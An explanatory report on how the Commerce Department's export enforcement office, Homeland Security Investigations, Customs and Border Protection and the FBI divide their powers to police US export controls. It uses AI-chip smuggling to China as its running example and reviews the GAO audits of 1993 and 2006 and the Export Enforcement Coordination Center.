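# How Commerce, Homeland Security, the FBI and Customs share the enforcement of US export controls

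## The agencies and the laws that let several of them investigate one export

Export controls are rules about which goods, software and technology may leave a country, where they may go and who may use them. In the United States, the State Department controls weapons, and the Commerce Department controls dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. The advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) are dual-use goods. Since October 2022, Commerce has required a licence to send the most powerful of these chips to China, and smugglers have tried to get them there without one.

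Four federal agencies do most of the enforcement of US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, issues the licences and employs its own criminal investigators in the Office of Export Enforcement (OEE). Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, investigates all kinds of smuggling. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates exports largely as part of its work against foreign spies. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) inspects cargo at ports and airports. OEE, HSI and the FBI may each open a criminal case on the same shipment, an arrangement that lawyers call concurrent jurisdiction. This may mean that more officials are looking for a diverted shipment, but it may also scatter the evidence so that no one has enough to act.

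Commerce issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the governing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The regulations list the controlled goods and set out which destinations and users need a licence. Congress let other agencies enforce these rules too. The act's enforcement section, 50 U.S.C. 4820, gives the Commerce Secretary powers "in addition to relevant enforcement authorities of other Federal agencies", and its last subsection preserves any powers the Department of Homeland Security already had.

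### One server, from sale to final user

Suppose a dealer in Texas buys a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, tells the seller it is for an American data centre, and intends to send it to China through Malaysia. Exporting such chips, or the baseboards that carry them, to China, including Hong Kong, required a licence throughout the period covered by *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), an OEE agent's affidavit about a smuggling network in Texas and New Jersey.

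A sale inside the United States needs no export licence or export declaration, so it leaves almost no trace in government files, and the seller's own staff are best placed to notice something odd. An agency learns of the sale if the seller reports the order, an informant talks, or agents are already watching the buyer. At this stage OEE can use section 4820, which lets Commerce demand books and records from anyone subject to the Act and issue subpoenas without first going to a court. If the recipient refuses, a federal district court can order compliance and punish disobedience as contempt. In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). FBI and HSI agents would usually get such records through a grand jury subpoena,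 which requires a prosecutor.

Once the dealer books a flight for the server, the exporter or its freight forwarder must by law file Electronic Export Information in the Automated Export System (AES), which CBP runs for outbound shipments. Fox explains that a filing is required for goods worth $2,500 or more and for goods of any value that need a licence. An AI server is worth many times that amount. The filing gives the parties, the destination and a description of the goods, and it has a field for the classification number, on which the need for a licence depends.

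Investigators can search these filings, but a search works best when they already have a name. In May 2025 the agents on Fox's case queried AES for one New York shipping company and found shipments described as "adapters" and marked as needing no licence, with the classification field blank. Fox treats the blank field as a sign of concealment. But AES holds only what exporters enter. If the Texas dealer describes the server as ordinary office equipment and supplies a plausible classification number, the entry looks like an honest one. The false description is itself a crime, so agents who uncover it have a possible charge even if they cannot prove where the server would have ended up.

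A CBP officer at the airport may open the crate without a warrant. If the contents do not match the declaration, CBP can detain the goods while officials check their status. The officials would naturally ask BIS, whose staff know how the EAR classify the item and whether anyone holds a licence for it. If the goods needed a licence and had none, the government can then seize them as a step towards forfeiture, the permanent loss of the owner's title.

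OEE agents can also detain and seize goods, including before they reach the airport. Under a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation, 15 CFR 758.7, they may inspect, search and detain items at a freight forwarder's premises, a bonded warehouse or a factory, and may stop anyone from loading them onto an aircraft. BIS agents used these powers to remove the New Jersey goods from a warehouse. They found no licence or licence application that covered the goods, and sent a detention notice to a lawyer who said he represented the owner. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reports over 700 detentions in one fiscal year, of goods worth more than $313 million, and over 2,600 seizures. Those totals cover everything that Commerce controls, including firearms, and the bureau gave no separate count for chips.

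If nobody stops the server, it lands in Malaysia, where American agents have no power to search or arrest. The EAR also apply to re-exports, such as sending the server on to China, so the dealer's partners abroad are breaking American law when they book the second flight, which no AES filing records.

The transit country also matters because it can make the first leg of the journey look lawful. Smugglers in Fox's case declared customers in places such as Taiwan or Thailand because chips bound for those places needed no licence. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that on 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule requiring licences for AI chips going to five more countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) lists them as Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia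 and Brazil. The practical effect should be at American ports, where an officer who finds controlled chips addressed to Kuala Lumpur can now ask for the licence. Previously, the officer would have needed some evidence about the onward journey. The rule also covers certain foreign data centre activities that involve remote access to computing power, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). CBP has no shipment to inspect when a customer rents chips over the internet.

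Abroad, the main American tool is the end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. A check shows only what was there on the day of the visit. BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas in July 2026, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), testimony by the under secretary who runs the bureau. It also sends OEE agents from the United States on shorter trips. According to the budget submission, there were over 1,440 checks in 60 countries in a single year. These visits require the host government's consent and often its help. Singaporean law enforcement officers accompanied BIS agents when they visited Megaspeed in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive. HSI and the FBI keep attachés at embassies who can ask the local police for help, but like BIS agents, they cannot search a foreign warehouse on their own authority.

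Once the server is running in China, US officials may not even be able to visit it. Kurland (2024) told the Senate that BIS placed 63 parties on its Unverified List in 2023, and that 31 of them were parties in China for which it could not get a check scheduled in time. The list names foreign companies whose reliability BIS could not confirm. The agencies can still act from a distance. Prosecutors can charge people who may never appear in an American court. BIS can order the exporter to bring the goods back. If an interagency committee agrees, BIS can also place the user on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties to whom exports need a special licence. The FBI may learn from intelligence sources where the server went, long after CBP could have stopped it.

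### The powers of each agency and their limits

OEE's agents have police powers within a narrow field. Section 4820 authorises Commerce to carry firearms, execute warrants, make arrests, inspect and search goods, detain and seize them, and conduct investigations at home and abroad, all to enforce ECRA and the rules under it. Related statutes widen the field somewhat, but OEE agents have no general authority to investigate federal crime. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Office of Export Enforcement (OEE)* page describes the office as the only federal law enforcement agency that works exclusively on export controls.

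Section 4820 also gives Commerce detailed authority for undercover work. Commerce may rent premises, set up a company and run it as a business, put the money in a bank and use the proceeds to cover the operation's costs. If it later sells or winds up a company worth more than $50,000 net, it must report this to the Comptroller General. The same part of the Act amended the wiretap statute, 18 U.S.C. 2516, which lists the offences for which investigators may ask a court for permission to intercept communications.

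15 CFR 758.7 allows OEE to search at any location inside or outside the United States, but a later paragraph of the regulation requires it to act within the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a search warrant unless the courts recognise an exception. The exceptions mentioned in the regulation are consent, urgent circumstances, searches that accompany a lawful arrest, and border searches. An agent who wants to open crates in a private warehouse far from any port would ordinarily need the owner's consent or a warrant. To seize property, agents must have probable cause to believe that it is subject to forfeiture. The regulation sets no such threshold for detaining property and no limit on the number of days it can be held.

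OEE can use customs-law procedures to transfer ownership of goods to the government without going to court, which is called administrative forfeiture. These procedures generally cover only goods worth $500,000 or less. For goods worth as much as the shipment that BIS detained in New Jersey, about $30.3 million, Justice Department lawyers normally have to seek forfeiture in court.

HSI and CBP draw on customs law, which is much older than ECRA. Under 19 U.S.C. 1589a, a customs officer may carry a firearm, serve warrants and subpoenas, and arrest without a warrant anyone who commits a federal offence in the officer's presence or whom the officer has reasonable grounds to suspect of a felony. Officers of both agencies inherited these powers when Congress broke up the Customs Service after 2002. They cover federal offences in general, so an HSI agent who finds money laundering or visa fraud while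 investigating a chip case can pursue that too. HSI also has a statute for undercover operations, 19 U.S.C. 2081, much like Commerce's. CBP mostly leaves long investigations to HSI.

Customs status lets an officer open cargo without a warrant or any suspicion of wrongdoing, which is the most important power to have at a port. The power applies at the border and at places that courts treat as its equivalent, such as an international airport. Federal appeals courts have applied it to exports as well as imports.

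The central statute on the seizure of exports is 22 U.S.C. 401. Although its heading is *Illegal exportation of war materials*, it covers arms "or other articles" exported in violation of law, including servers. Officials may seize goods when someone attempts to export them illegally, or when there is probable cause to believe that an illegal export is planned, under way or complete. Congress gave this power to the Treasury Secretary, who then had charge of customs, and to anyone the President might authorise. In 1960 President Eisenhower issued an executive order authorising the Attorney General and designated Justice Department officers. In 1997 Congress added the Commerce Secretary, for any goods except arms and munitions. Officials of three departments can therefore seize the same server under this section.

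The agencies' legal powers at the ports used to overlap less. The Export Administration Act, which ECRA replaced, authorised the Customs Service to search, detain and seize goods at ports of entry and exit, and made Commerce responsible for checks abroad (U.S. Code, 2017). ECRA contains no comparable division by place. It lists search, detention and seizure among Commerce's powers and leaves Homeland Security's powers unchanged.

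The FBI has no export statute of its own. A Justice Department regulation, 28 CFR 0.85, directs it to investigate violations of federal law except where the responsibility belongs exclusively to another agency. Congress framed Commerce's powers under ECRA as an addition to those of other agencies, so the exception does not keep the FBI out of chip cases. The regulation also puts the bureau in charge of investigating espionage and sabotage, including violations of the export laws that relate to foreign counterintelligence. Executive Order 12333, the 1981 order on intelligence work, has the bureau coordinate counterintelligence inside the United States. An export case is easy to link to counterintelligence when the buyer is a Chinese military institute. If the buyer is a trading company that resells to anyone who pays, the FBI can use its general power to investigate crime.

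Under 18 U.S.C. 3052, FBI agents may serve warrants and make arrests for any federal offence, and they run undercover operations under guidelines from the Attorney General. In counterintelligence work, they can also obtain orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to monitor agents of foreign powers, a power the other agencies lack. But they do not have a customs officer's authority to open cargo without a warrant. In *United States v. Soto-Soto* (1979), a federal appeals court rejected a warrantless search by an FBI agent at the Mexican border because Congress had entrusted such searches to customs and immigration officers. An FBI agent who wants to search a suspicious crate at an airport therefore has to get a warrant or consent, or bring in CBP.

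### Who may see the licence files

In ordinary casework, agents notice the division of labour most when they need licence files. Only BIS holds the complete record of who applied for a licence, what they said about the buyer, and what conditions BIS attached. Without that record, an HSI or FBI agent may know that a server went to Malaysia but not whether the exporter had permission to send it.

Section 4820 bars release of this information to the public unless the Commerce Secretary finds that release is in the national interest, but it requires officials to share the information within the government. An official who obtains information relevant to enforcing the Act "shall furnish" it to each agency with enforcement responsibilities. The President must ensure that the heads of those agencies consult regularly and exchange the licensing and enforcement information needed for enforcement.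 Information may also be shared, case by case, with agencies that have no enforcement authority under the Act.

The duty to share has two weak points. First, Congress did not list the agencies that count as having enforcement authority. Homeland Security has a good claim, since the section mentions its powers by name, but the FBI is not mentioned and could in principle fall under the optional rule. Second, the duty applies only so far as it is consistent with protecting intelligence and law enforcement sources and methods, so an agency that wants to keep a lead to itself can often point to a source that needs protection. The duty also excludes certain census and tax information.

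Much of the sharing depends on where agents are stationed. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), OEE has placed agents in 15 FBI field offices, including Detroit, Seattle and Tampa, and in HSI's Baltimore office. HSI also runs the Export Enforcement Coordination Center, where agencies compare cases. OEE would struggle to cover the country alone. By Kessler's figures, the whole enforcement unit of BIS, which includes analysts and antiboycott staff as well as OEE's agents, had 299 positions in July 2026. In its 2025 budget submission, BIS reported an average of 23 cases for each of its field agents, against 6 to 10 for FBI and HSI agents on comparable work. BIS was requesting money in that submission, and it did not explain how it had counted the other agencies' cases.

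### Criminal cases and administrative ones

Smuggling a single server out of the country can involve at least three federal crimes. A wilful violation of ECRA carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million under 50 U.S.C. 4819. Smuggling goods out of the country carries up to ten years under 18 U.S.C. 554. Knowingly filing false export information, or knowingly failing to file it, carries up to five years and a fine of up to $10,000 under 13 U.S.C. 305.

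The smuggling offence applies at the earliest stage. It covers anyone who buys, hides, sells or helps to move goods before export, knowing that someone intends to export them illegally, so the Texas dealer may be guilty while the server is still in a warehouse in Houston. The section does not specify an investigating agency, and OEE, HSI and the FBI all use it. But it applies only to exports "contrary to any law or regulation of the United States", and for a chip that law will nearly always be the EAR, so HSI may depend on BIS to establish that the server needed a licence even if it builds the entire case itself.

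For the filing offence, however, Congress gave two agencies the job of investigating in the statute itself. Commerce may assign OEE officers, under policies that the Attorney General has approved, and the head of Customs may assign customs officers.

Only Commerce can enforce the EAR administratively. Only BIS can grant, refuse or revoke a licence, and only Commerce can impose a civil penalty for breaking the EAR or issue a denial order, which bars a person or company from taking part in exports of American goods. An administrative law judge hears contested cases without a jury. Because the standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial, and Commerce generally need not show that the exporter knew of the violation, the administrative route is the realistic one against a company that broke the rules through carelessness rather than dishonesty.

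Peters (2026), the assistant secretary for export enforcement, testified in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the maximum civil penalty under ECRA is twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. The doubling rule therefore applies to any transaction above roughly $187,000. Peters also reported a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, a maker of chip-making equipment, and called it the statutory maximum, which implies unlawful sales of about $126 million. He still thought the maximum penalties were too low to deter violations.

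Other agencies have different ways to penalize an exporter without a trial. CBP can keep the goods if forfeiture succeeds. Commerce can impose civil penalties for late or false export filings, up to $10,000 per violation under the text of section 305, unless the Secretary delegates that function to another agency. Neither HSI nor the FBI can fine anyone for violating the EAR. If they cannot prove intent, the case ends unless they hand it to Commerce.

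### The Justice Department's decision

Federal prosecutors, not the four agencies, decide whether to charge someone and with which of the three offences, though an agent can swear out a complaint before a magistrate judge, as Fox did in Houston. The prosecutors usually work for the United States attorney for a district where part of the crime took place. A chip may pass through several districts on its way out of the country, so more than one office may be able to prosecute.

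The Counterintelligence and Export Control Section of the Justice Department's National Security Division supervises export prosecutions across the country. Department policy has long required local prosecutors to get the division's approval before they charge a violation of the export control statutes, because an indictment may expose an intelligence source or upset a negotiation that they may not know about. The division also prepares the government's applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, so its lawyers are likely to see what the FBI has collected as well as what OEE or HSI brings in.

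Prosecutors can also determine who leads an investigation. Commerce opened the Megaspeed case in 2024 and made the end-use check the following June. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation, according to the joint statement. Commerce keeps its administrative powers in such a case, but using them early would reveal the investigation, because a penalty notice or a listing alerts the target. By mid-November 2026, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice.

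The table sets the powers of the four agencies side by side, as they apply to a shipment of AI chips.

| Power | OEE (Commerce) | HSI (Homeland Security) | CBP (Homeland Security) | FBI (Justice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal investigation | Yes, for ECRA and related export offences | Yes, for smuggling and other federal offences | Limited; refers most cases to HSI or OEE | Yes, for federal crime generally and counterintelligence |
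| Arrest | Yes, to enforce export laws | Yes, for any federal offence | Yes, for any federal offence | Yes, for any federal offence |
| Search warrants | Yes | Yes | Yes, but HSI usually does this | Yes |
| Undercover work | Yes, under ECRA | Yes, under customs law | Leaves it to HSI | Yes, under Attorney General's guidelines |
| Border search without a warrant | Yes, within the limits that courts set | Yes, as customs officers | Yes; its daily work | No, unless customs officers carry it out |
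| Detention of cargo | Yes, at ports and inland | Yes | Yes, mainly at ports | Yes, with probable cause, by the Attorney General's designation |
| Seizure | Yes, with probable cause; not arms under 22 U.S.C. 401 | Yes, with probable cause | Yes, with probable cause | Yes, with a warrant or by the Attorney General's designation |
| Licence files | Direct access within BIS | Through BIS, which has a duty to share | Through BIS, which has a duty to share | Through BIS; the Act does not name the FBI |
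| Licences, EAR penalties and denial orders | Brings cases; other Commerce officials decide | No | No | No |
| Decision to prosecute | No | No | No | No; Justice Department prosecutors decide |

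## Commerce and Customs in the audits of 1993 and 2006

Commerce has had the basic authority to enforce dual-use controls since 1949, according to a March 1984 White House statement (Reagan Library, 1984). It issued a regulation authorising the Customs Service, then part of the Treasury, to help. Customs inspectors already worked at the ports, and Commerce saw no need for a second inspection force.

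In the early 1980s, alarm over Soviet purchases of Western technology led both Commerce and Customs to expand. Customs launched Operation Exodus, a programme against illegal exports, in 1981. Commerce replaced its Compliance Division with the Office of Export Enforcement (OEE). An interagency group under President Carter had already concluded that the government's combined enforcement needed to be much stronger, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983).

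In 1983 a Senate bill proposed giving all enforcement to Customs. Lionel Olmer, an under secretary of Commerce, opposed it in testimony printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Export Administration Act of 1983* (1984). He argued that agents need daily contact with the officials who issue licences, and that those officials need to know what the agents have found. He also played down the port seizures for which Customs was becoming known, saying that virtually all the goods seized under the export act were going to legitimate buyers and that the exporters had merely made paperwork mistakes. Olmer was defending his own department, but his point applies to any enforcement agency that uses seizure counts to measure how much smuggling it prevents.

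President Reagan decided in March 1984 to keep both the Commerce and Customs enforcement forces. He told them to carry out a memorandum of 16 January 1984, which made Customs responsible for dealing with foreign governments during investigations, except in six countries, including Japan and Sweden, where trade ministries enforced the controls. Commerce had also made an agreement with the FBI in 1983 that covered some coordination between their headquarters.

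The quarrel went on in the newspapers. Agres (1985), in *Technology protection stirs inter-agency war*, described two cases that the departments used against each other. Commerce had licensed the sale of a powerful Digital Equipment computer to a South African firm controlled by a fugitive, and in November 1983 Customs and West German agents stopped it on its way to Moscow. In a leaked analysis, Commerce then accused Customs of knowing for 16 months about an illegal shipment of some 87 helicopters to North Korea and doing nothing. If both accusations were fair, each agency had caught something the other missed, which is the best argument for having both enforce the controls.

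In 1985 Congress amended the export act to divide enforcement by place, a division that ECRA later dropped. The amended act put Customs in charge at the ports and gave it the lead in investigations abroad. It also required the agencies to exchange licensing and enforcement information. Commerce and Customs soon disagreed about what the law meant. Customs held that a freight forwarder's premises could count as a port, while Commerce held that only an actual port could. In 1987 each agency wrote its own version of the procedures. Customs treated its version as an agreement between them, but Commerce said it had never agreed to it. A short letter of understanding followed in 1989, but talks on a full memorandum failed that year and again in 1992.

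### The audit of December 1993

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which was renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004, began examining the two agencies in January 1992. Its staff read internal correspondence and selected case files, and visited six of Commerce's eight field offices and the Customs offices in the same cities. They also interviewed 36 current and former Justice Department attorneys who had handled enough export cases to compare the two agencies' work. GAO (1993) acknowledged that it could not directly assess how effective either agency was, because nobody had data on the volume of undetected illegal exports.

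The table gives the auditors' main counts of staff and cases. Years are fiscal years, and the results exclude cases that an agency reported as joint.

| | Commerce | Customs |
|---|---|---|
| Special agents | 66, all on export controls | About 3,000, on all the laws Customs enforced |
| Field offices | 8 in the United States | 137 in the United States, 23 abroad |
| Effort on dual-use cases, 1988 | 111 staff in OEE | 129 agent staff years |
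| Effort on dual-use cases, 1992 | 79 staff in OEE | 89 agent staff years |
| Arrests, indictments and convictions, 1990 | 20 | 92 |
| Arrests, indictments and convictions, 1992 | 14 | 18 |

After the Soviet bloc collapsed, the United States stopped controlling many goods, and licence applications dropped from 97,902 in 1988 to 25,631 in 1992. Fewer controlled goods meant fewer crimes to find, so the fall in results does not prove that enforcement got worse. The figures also do not show that one agency did better work than the other. Prosecutors accepted about a third of the cases and defendants that each agency referred, and most of the attorneys saw no significant difference in quality.

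Commerce and Customs did not agree on which cases they had worked together. For 1988 to 1992, Customs counted 51 arrests, indictments and convictions from joint cases, and Commerce counted 89. Of the 108 significant export cases from 1981 to 1992 on the Justice Department's list, only 21 were joint.

GAO called poor cooperation "perhaps the most serious impediment to effective enforcement" that it had identified. In the most damaging example, in early 1988, a Commerce agent telephoned a foreign company that Customs was investigating. Customs said that the call compromised its investigation and that the goods were diverted as a result. Commerce admitted the agent had broken policy but said he had called because Customs was not answering its inquiries.

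A dispute in 1992 held up several investigations for months. In May, Commerce asked Customs to agree to let Commerce agents travel to several countries. Customs refused in June and asked for the leads instead. Commerce then went directly to the American embassies, with letters of support from federal prosecutors. Customs complained to the State Department, which withdrew the agents' clearances. By late 1992 the agencies had agreed to work the cases jointly. Commerce officials said that without the dispute they would already have finished the criminal phases of the investigations.

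Other disputes affected goods that agents had already stopped. Commerce could detain and seize goods but had no power of forfeiture, so it needed another agency, often Customs, to take over a seizure. Customs sometimes declined because it doubted that Commerce had searched the goods lawfully and feared liability. In one case, more than seven months passed before the shipment was formally seized. In another, Commerce had detained the goods two years before Customs confirmed that it would not help.

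The longest dispute was over access to Commerce's licence files, which Customs had sought since the early 1980s. Customs headquarters could check whether a licence number was valid and look up the matching application. But staff had to make a separate manual request to find out what else a company had applied for, or whether Commerce had refused it before. Customs officials said this was too slow for an inspector with a shipment about to leave. Commerce objected to the cost of fuller access, worried that it would slow its computers, and cited its duty to keep exporters' information confidential. The dispute affects detection because an inspector who cannot see a buyer's history has less reason to examine a shipment.

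GAO thought the 1985 law was clear enough on most of these points, but that the agencies lacked a reason to cooperate. They competed for arrests and convictions as proof of their performance, so an agency that passed a good lead to another also gave up the credit.

Many of the Justice Department attorneys thought it wasteful to have two agencies doing the same work, and most favoured giving the criminal cases to Customs. Commerce asked the auditors to delete these opinions, arguing that prosecutors knew too little about licence screening, penalties imposed without trial or visits to companies to make an informed choice. The Justice Department said it could not verify the opinions because it did not know who had given them. The objections have some weight, because prosecutors can see duplicated work in the cases that reach them but have no special knowledge of shipments that neither agency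 noticed.

GAO considered five ways to organise enforcement and preferred two of them. Congress could keep enforcement split between Commerce and Customs but require them to share licence data, coordinate investigations and run more of them jointly. Alternatively, it could give all dual-use criminal investigations to Customs, which had far more agents, offices abroad and the power to search at the border without a warrant. GAO warned that, after such a transfer, Customs might neglect dual-use goods and investigators might lose touch with licensing. It suggested that Congress could require Customs to set aside a fixed number of staff for the work.

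Customs rejected that idea, but the figures in its reply show why the auditors were worried. In 1992 the two agencies together spent about 155 staff years on dual-use cases and obtained seven indictments, while Customs alone spent 145 staff years on arms cases and obtained 120. A manager who wanted indictments would have moved agents to arms cases, regardless of the danger from dual-use goods.

On 9 September 1993, before the audit appeared, the agencies finally signed two agreements. Under one, Commerce would send Customs licence data every day for Customs inspectors and agents to use. The other set procedures for investigations abroad, work at ports, joint cases and referrals for civil penalties. GAO welcomed the agreements but wanted someone to monitor compliance. Congress made no fundamental change to the law, and GAO eventually closed its proposal as not implemented, though plans for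 a merger came up again later.

One of the auditors' lower-ranked options was to keep both agencies and give Commerce more of the powers that Customs had. They warned that this could intensify the competition between the two. Of the options, ECRA later came closest to this one, and it has removed some causes of dispute because Commerce can now forfeit many goods itself.

### The audit of December 2006

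By 2006, the auditors had three investigative agencies to consider. The former Customs agents had worked for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) since 2003, and the FBI had become more prominent since November 2004, when the Justice Department gave it the lead on counterintelligence export cases. GAO's *Export Controls* (2006) found that Commerce's Office of Export Enforcement, ICE and the FBI had concurrent jurisdiction over dual-use cases but no formal agreement covering all three. ICE and the FBI had no formal agreement with each other either. The 1993 agreement between Commerce and Customs was still in force, although it referred to the Customs Service, which no longer existed.

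The auditors asked more than 115 inspectors, investigators and prosecutors in California, Florida, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York a structured set of questions. They also reviewed selected files on licence determinations, which are rulings that tell investigators whether an item needs a licence and are made by licensing officials. They removed some examples that involved law enforcement methods from the published report.

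In one case that the auditors did publish, the FBI arrested an exporter and held goods worth $500,000 without coordinating with OEE and ICE. Commerce determined that the goods did not need a licence. The FBI then asked the National Security Agency, which considered them a high risk to national security but had no authority to decide whether they needed a licence. The government did not pursue criminal charges. Commerce denied that the case showed a lack of coordination. The auditors answered that the agencies had been in contact beforehand but had not decided together how to proceed.

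Two other cases collapsed because licensing officials changed their minds. OEE agents carried out search warrants after Commerce told them some equipment was subject to missile controls. Commerce later decided the equipment needed no licence, and OEE closed the case. In 2005 ICE obtained search and arrest warrants against a Chinese national based on an initial State Department review. Nine months later ICE learned that neither State nor Commerce controlled the item. Requests for rulings on whether items were controlled took from one day to eight months in fiscal year 2005. Licensing officials said they often received incomplete descriptions of the goods. Overlapping jurisdiction does not explain these failures very well, since OEE works in the same bureau as Commerce's licensing officers and its case still failed.

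Disagreement over who should lead was worst in counterintelligence cases. In its reply to the auditors, the Department of Homeland Security complained that nobody had defined when an export case was related to counterintelligence. FBI managers had once told ICE that every technology transfer case involving China met that description. ICE believed that few such cases involved spies and that most smugglers were businessmen who wanted money. Under the FBI's interpretation, the FBI would lead nearly every case of AI chips smuggled to China.

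When coordination worked, it was usually because the people involved got along. OEE, ICE and FBI agents in one city met every month as a task force. An OEE agent elsewhere had been on loan to ICE for seven years, which helped the two offices share information. The head of one OEE office said his agents worked well with one ICE office but not with another, because of disagreements about investigations 15 years earlier.

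The 1993 agreement required Commerce and Customs to open a joint investigation if both were pursuing the same target for related violations. This rule was hard to follow because agents did not always have full access to information about the other agency's open cases, and the two agencies had incompatible databases and classified information differently. Two offices could therefore investigate the same company without knowing that the rule applied.

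Commerce also did not learn systematically how criminal cases ended. The Justice Department recorded indictments and convictions but had no regular procedure for reporting them to the licensing agencies, which heard about them informally. Commerce can deny export privileges to someone convicted of an export crime, but only if it knows about the conviction. This gap weakened Olmer's 1983 argument for keeping enforcement close to licensing, because licensing officers were missing the results of cases that other agencies had investigated.

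CBP assigned most of its staff to people and goods entering the country, leaving few at the ports to inspect exports. At one of the busiest seaports, the number of officers checking exports could be five one day and none the next. CBP also had no formal way to tell whether an exporter had shipped more than a Commerce licence allowed, although it deducted each shipment from the total allowed under State Department licences.

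GAO recommended creating a task force on coordination among the investigative agencies, setting target times and improving guidance for licence determinations, and reporting regularly on the outcomes of criminal cases. It also asked Commerce to study whether CBP could deduct shipments from Commerce licences.

Commerce replied that coordination was already good and that the draft offered only three anecdotes as evidence of problems. It added that partner agencies had taken part in 24 of the 48 cases on its own list of major cases. The auditors pointed to the many agents who had described coordination as a challenge. Neither answer establishes how common the problems were. The interviews are good evidence that disputes occurred and damaged particular cases, but the auditors did not report what share of all cases was affected. Commerce's count includes only investigations that were successful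 or important enough to make the list. A lack of data also left the argument over deducting shipments unresolved. Commerce said it had seen no evidence that exporters were exceeding their licences by enough to matter, and the auditors replied that Commerce had never analysed its export data thoroughly enough to know.

Homeland Security agreed that coordination should improve but wanted to control how this was done. It proposed an Export Enforcement Coordination Center inside ICE, led by an ICE official with deputies from the FBI and Commerce. The center's staff would be able to search all three agencies' databases. Homeland Security opposed any substantive change to its existing arrangements with Commerce, which required Commerce to get its agreement to search or seize goods at ports.

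The agencies later took up most of the recommendations. According to GAO's follow-up notes, the FBI, ICE and OEE formed a task force in 2007, and in April of that year the Justice Department began sending State and Commerce quarterly reports on criminal cases. Commerce set a 35-day limit for licence determinations and averaged 23 days in fiscal year 2009. GAO closed only the recommendation on deducting shipments from Commerce licences as not implemented.

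The quarterly reports and the faster rulings are improvements that outsiders can check. The task force is harder to judge because its actions and results are classified, and the report that it was working came from the FBI itself. Neither the audits nor the follow-up measured how many illegal shipments had escaped all the agencies. GAO examined coordination again in 2012, and in March 2024 HSI and BIS signed another memorandum. Its aims included reducing the chance of duplicate investigations, according to ICE's *HSI, US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security Sign New MOU* (2024).

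## The Export Enforcement Coordination Center

Four years after the 2006 audit, President Obama created a coordination centre much like the one Homeland Security had proposed. In April 2010 he had announced a reform of export controls with four goals, which GAO later listed as one list of controlled goods, one licensing agency, one computer system and one body to coordinate enforcement. He created the coordinating body without waiting for Congress, by signing *Executive Order 13558* on 9 November 2010.

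Before the centre was created, the agencies coordinated enforcement through a voluntary network. In *Export Control Enforcement*, a page on its reform website, the Obama administration credited the network with some improvements but called for more comprehensive reform. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Executive Order Creates Export Enforcement Coordination Center* (2010), told its clients that with the new centre, separate visits from FBI, Treasury and ICE agents about the same export would become "a thing of the past".

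The order gives the Export Enforcement Coordination Center (E2C2) five duties, most of which address complaints in the earlier audits. E2C2 is the main forum where agencies coordinate enforcement and settle conflicts they have not resolved elsewhere. It passes information between law enforcement and the intelligence agencies, and it is a main point of contact between investigators and the officials who issue licences. It also coordinates the agencies' talks and visits to companies about export rules, and compiles statistics on criminal and administrative enforcement across the government.

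Under the order, a senior Homeland Security official directs the centre, with one deputy from Commerce and one from the Justice Department. The Director of National Intelligence chooses a fourth senior official as liaison with the intelligence agencies. In practice the director comes from HSI and the deputies from OEE and the FBI, according to ICE's *Counter-Proliferation Investigations* fact sheet. Homeland Security pays the running costs. The order only "encouraged" the other departments to lend staff, without reimbursement, so an agency short of agents has a reason to send few.

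The order names eight departments and offices, several of which contain more than one agency with an interest in exports. ICE counted 25 federal agencies as partners in its annual report for fiscal year 2024 and in a 2025 catalogue entry, *Export Enforcement Coordination Center*. The fact sheet gives the number as 24. When the centre opened in March 2012, the participants included the FBI, BIS, CBP, the Defense Criminal Investigative Service and the National Nuclear Security Administration, according to ICE's *New federal interagency enforcement center opens*.

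### One lead through deconfliction

Deconfliction means checking whether another agency is already working on the same person, company or shipment. The agencies have not published the centre's operating procedures, so the steps must be inferred from the order and official descriptions of the work.

In the example of the Texas dealer who plans to send an Nvidia server to China through Malaysia, a freight forwarder in Houston becomes suspicious and calls the local HSI office. Before approaching the dealer, the HSI agent would send the centre a deconfliction request naming the dealer, the dealer's company and the Malaysian buyer.

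The partner agencies then compare those names with their own records. ICE writes that the "partners" process the requests, which suggests that each agency searches its own files rather than HSI querying one shared database. The most useful records would be open and closed cases at OEE and the FBI. Because the centre also deals with licensing officials, the agent could ask whether the dealer's company had ever applied for a licence.

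Such a comparison may turn up nothing useful. If OEE is investigating the same scheme under the name of a different shell company, the request may return no match. The FBI may have a matching file but withhold it because the information came from an intelligence source. And if no other agency has heard of the dealer, deconfliction adds nothing to what the freight forwarder told HSI. Deconfliction can keep two agencies from interfering with each other's investigations and help them combine what they know about a case, but only after somebody has noticed the smuggling.

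If OEE already has an open case on the dealer, the two agents learn about each other, and they or their supervisors decide whether to work together or let one agency take over. The order does not favour either agency. An agency would have a good argument for leading if it had an informant inside the scheme or had opened its case a year earlier. If a federal prosecutor is already involved, the prosecutor's view will influence the decision.

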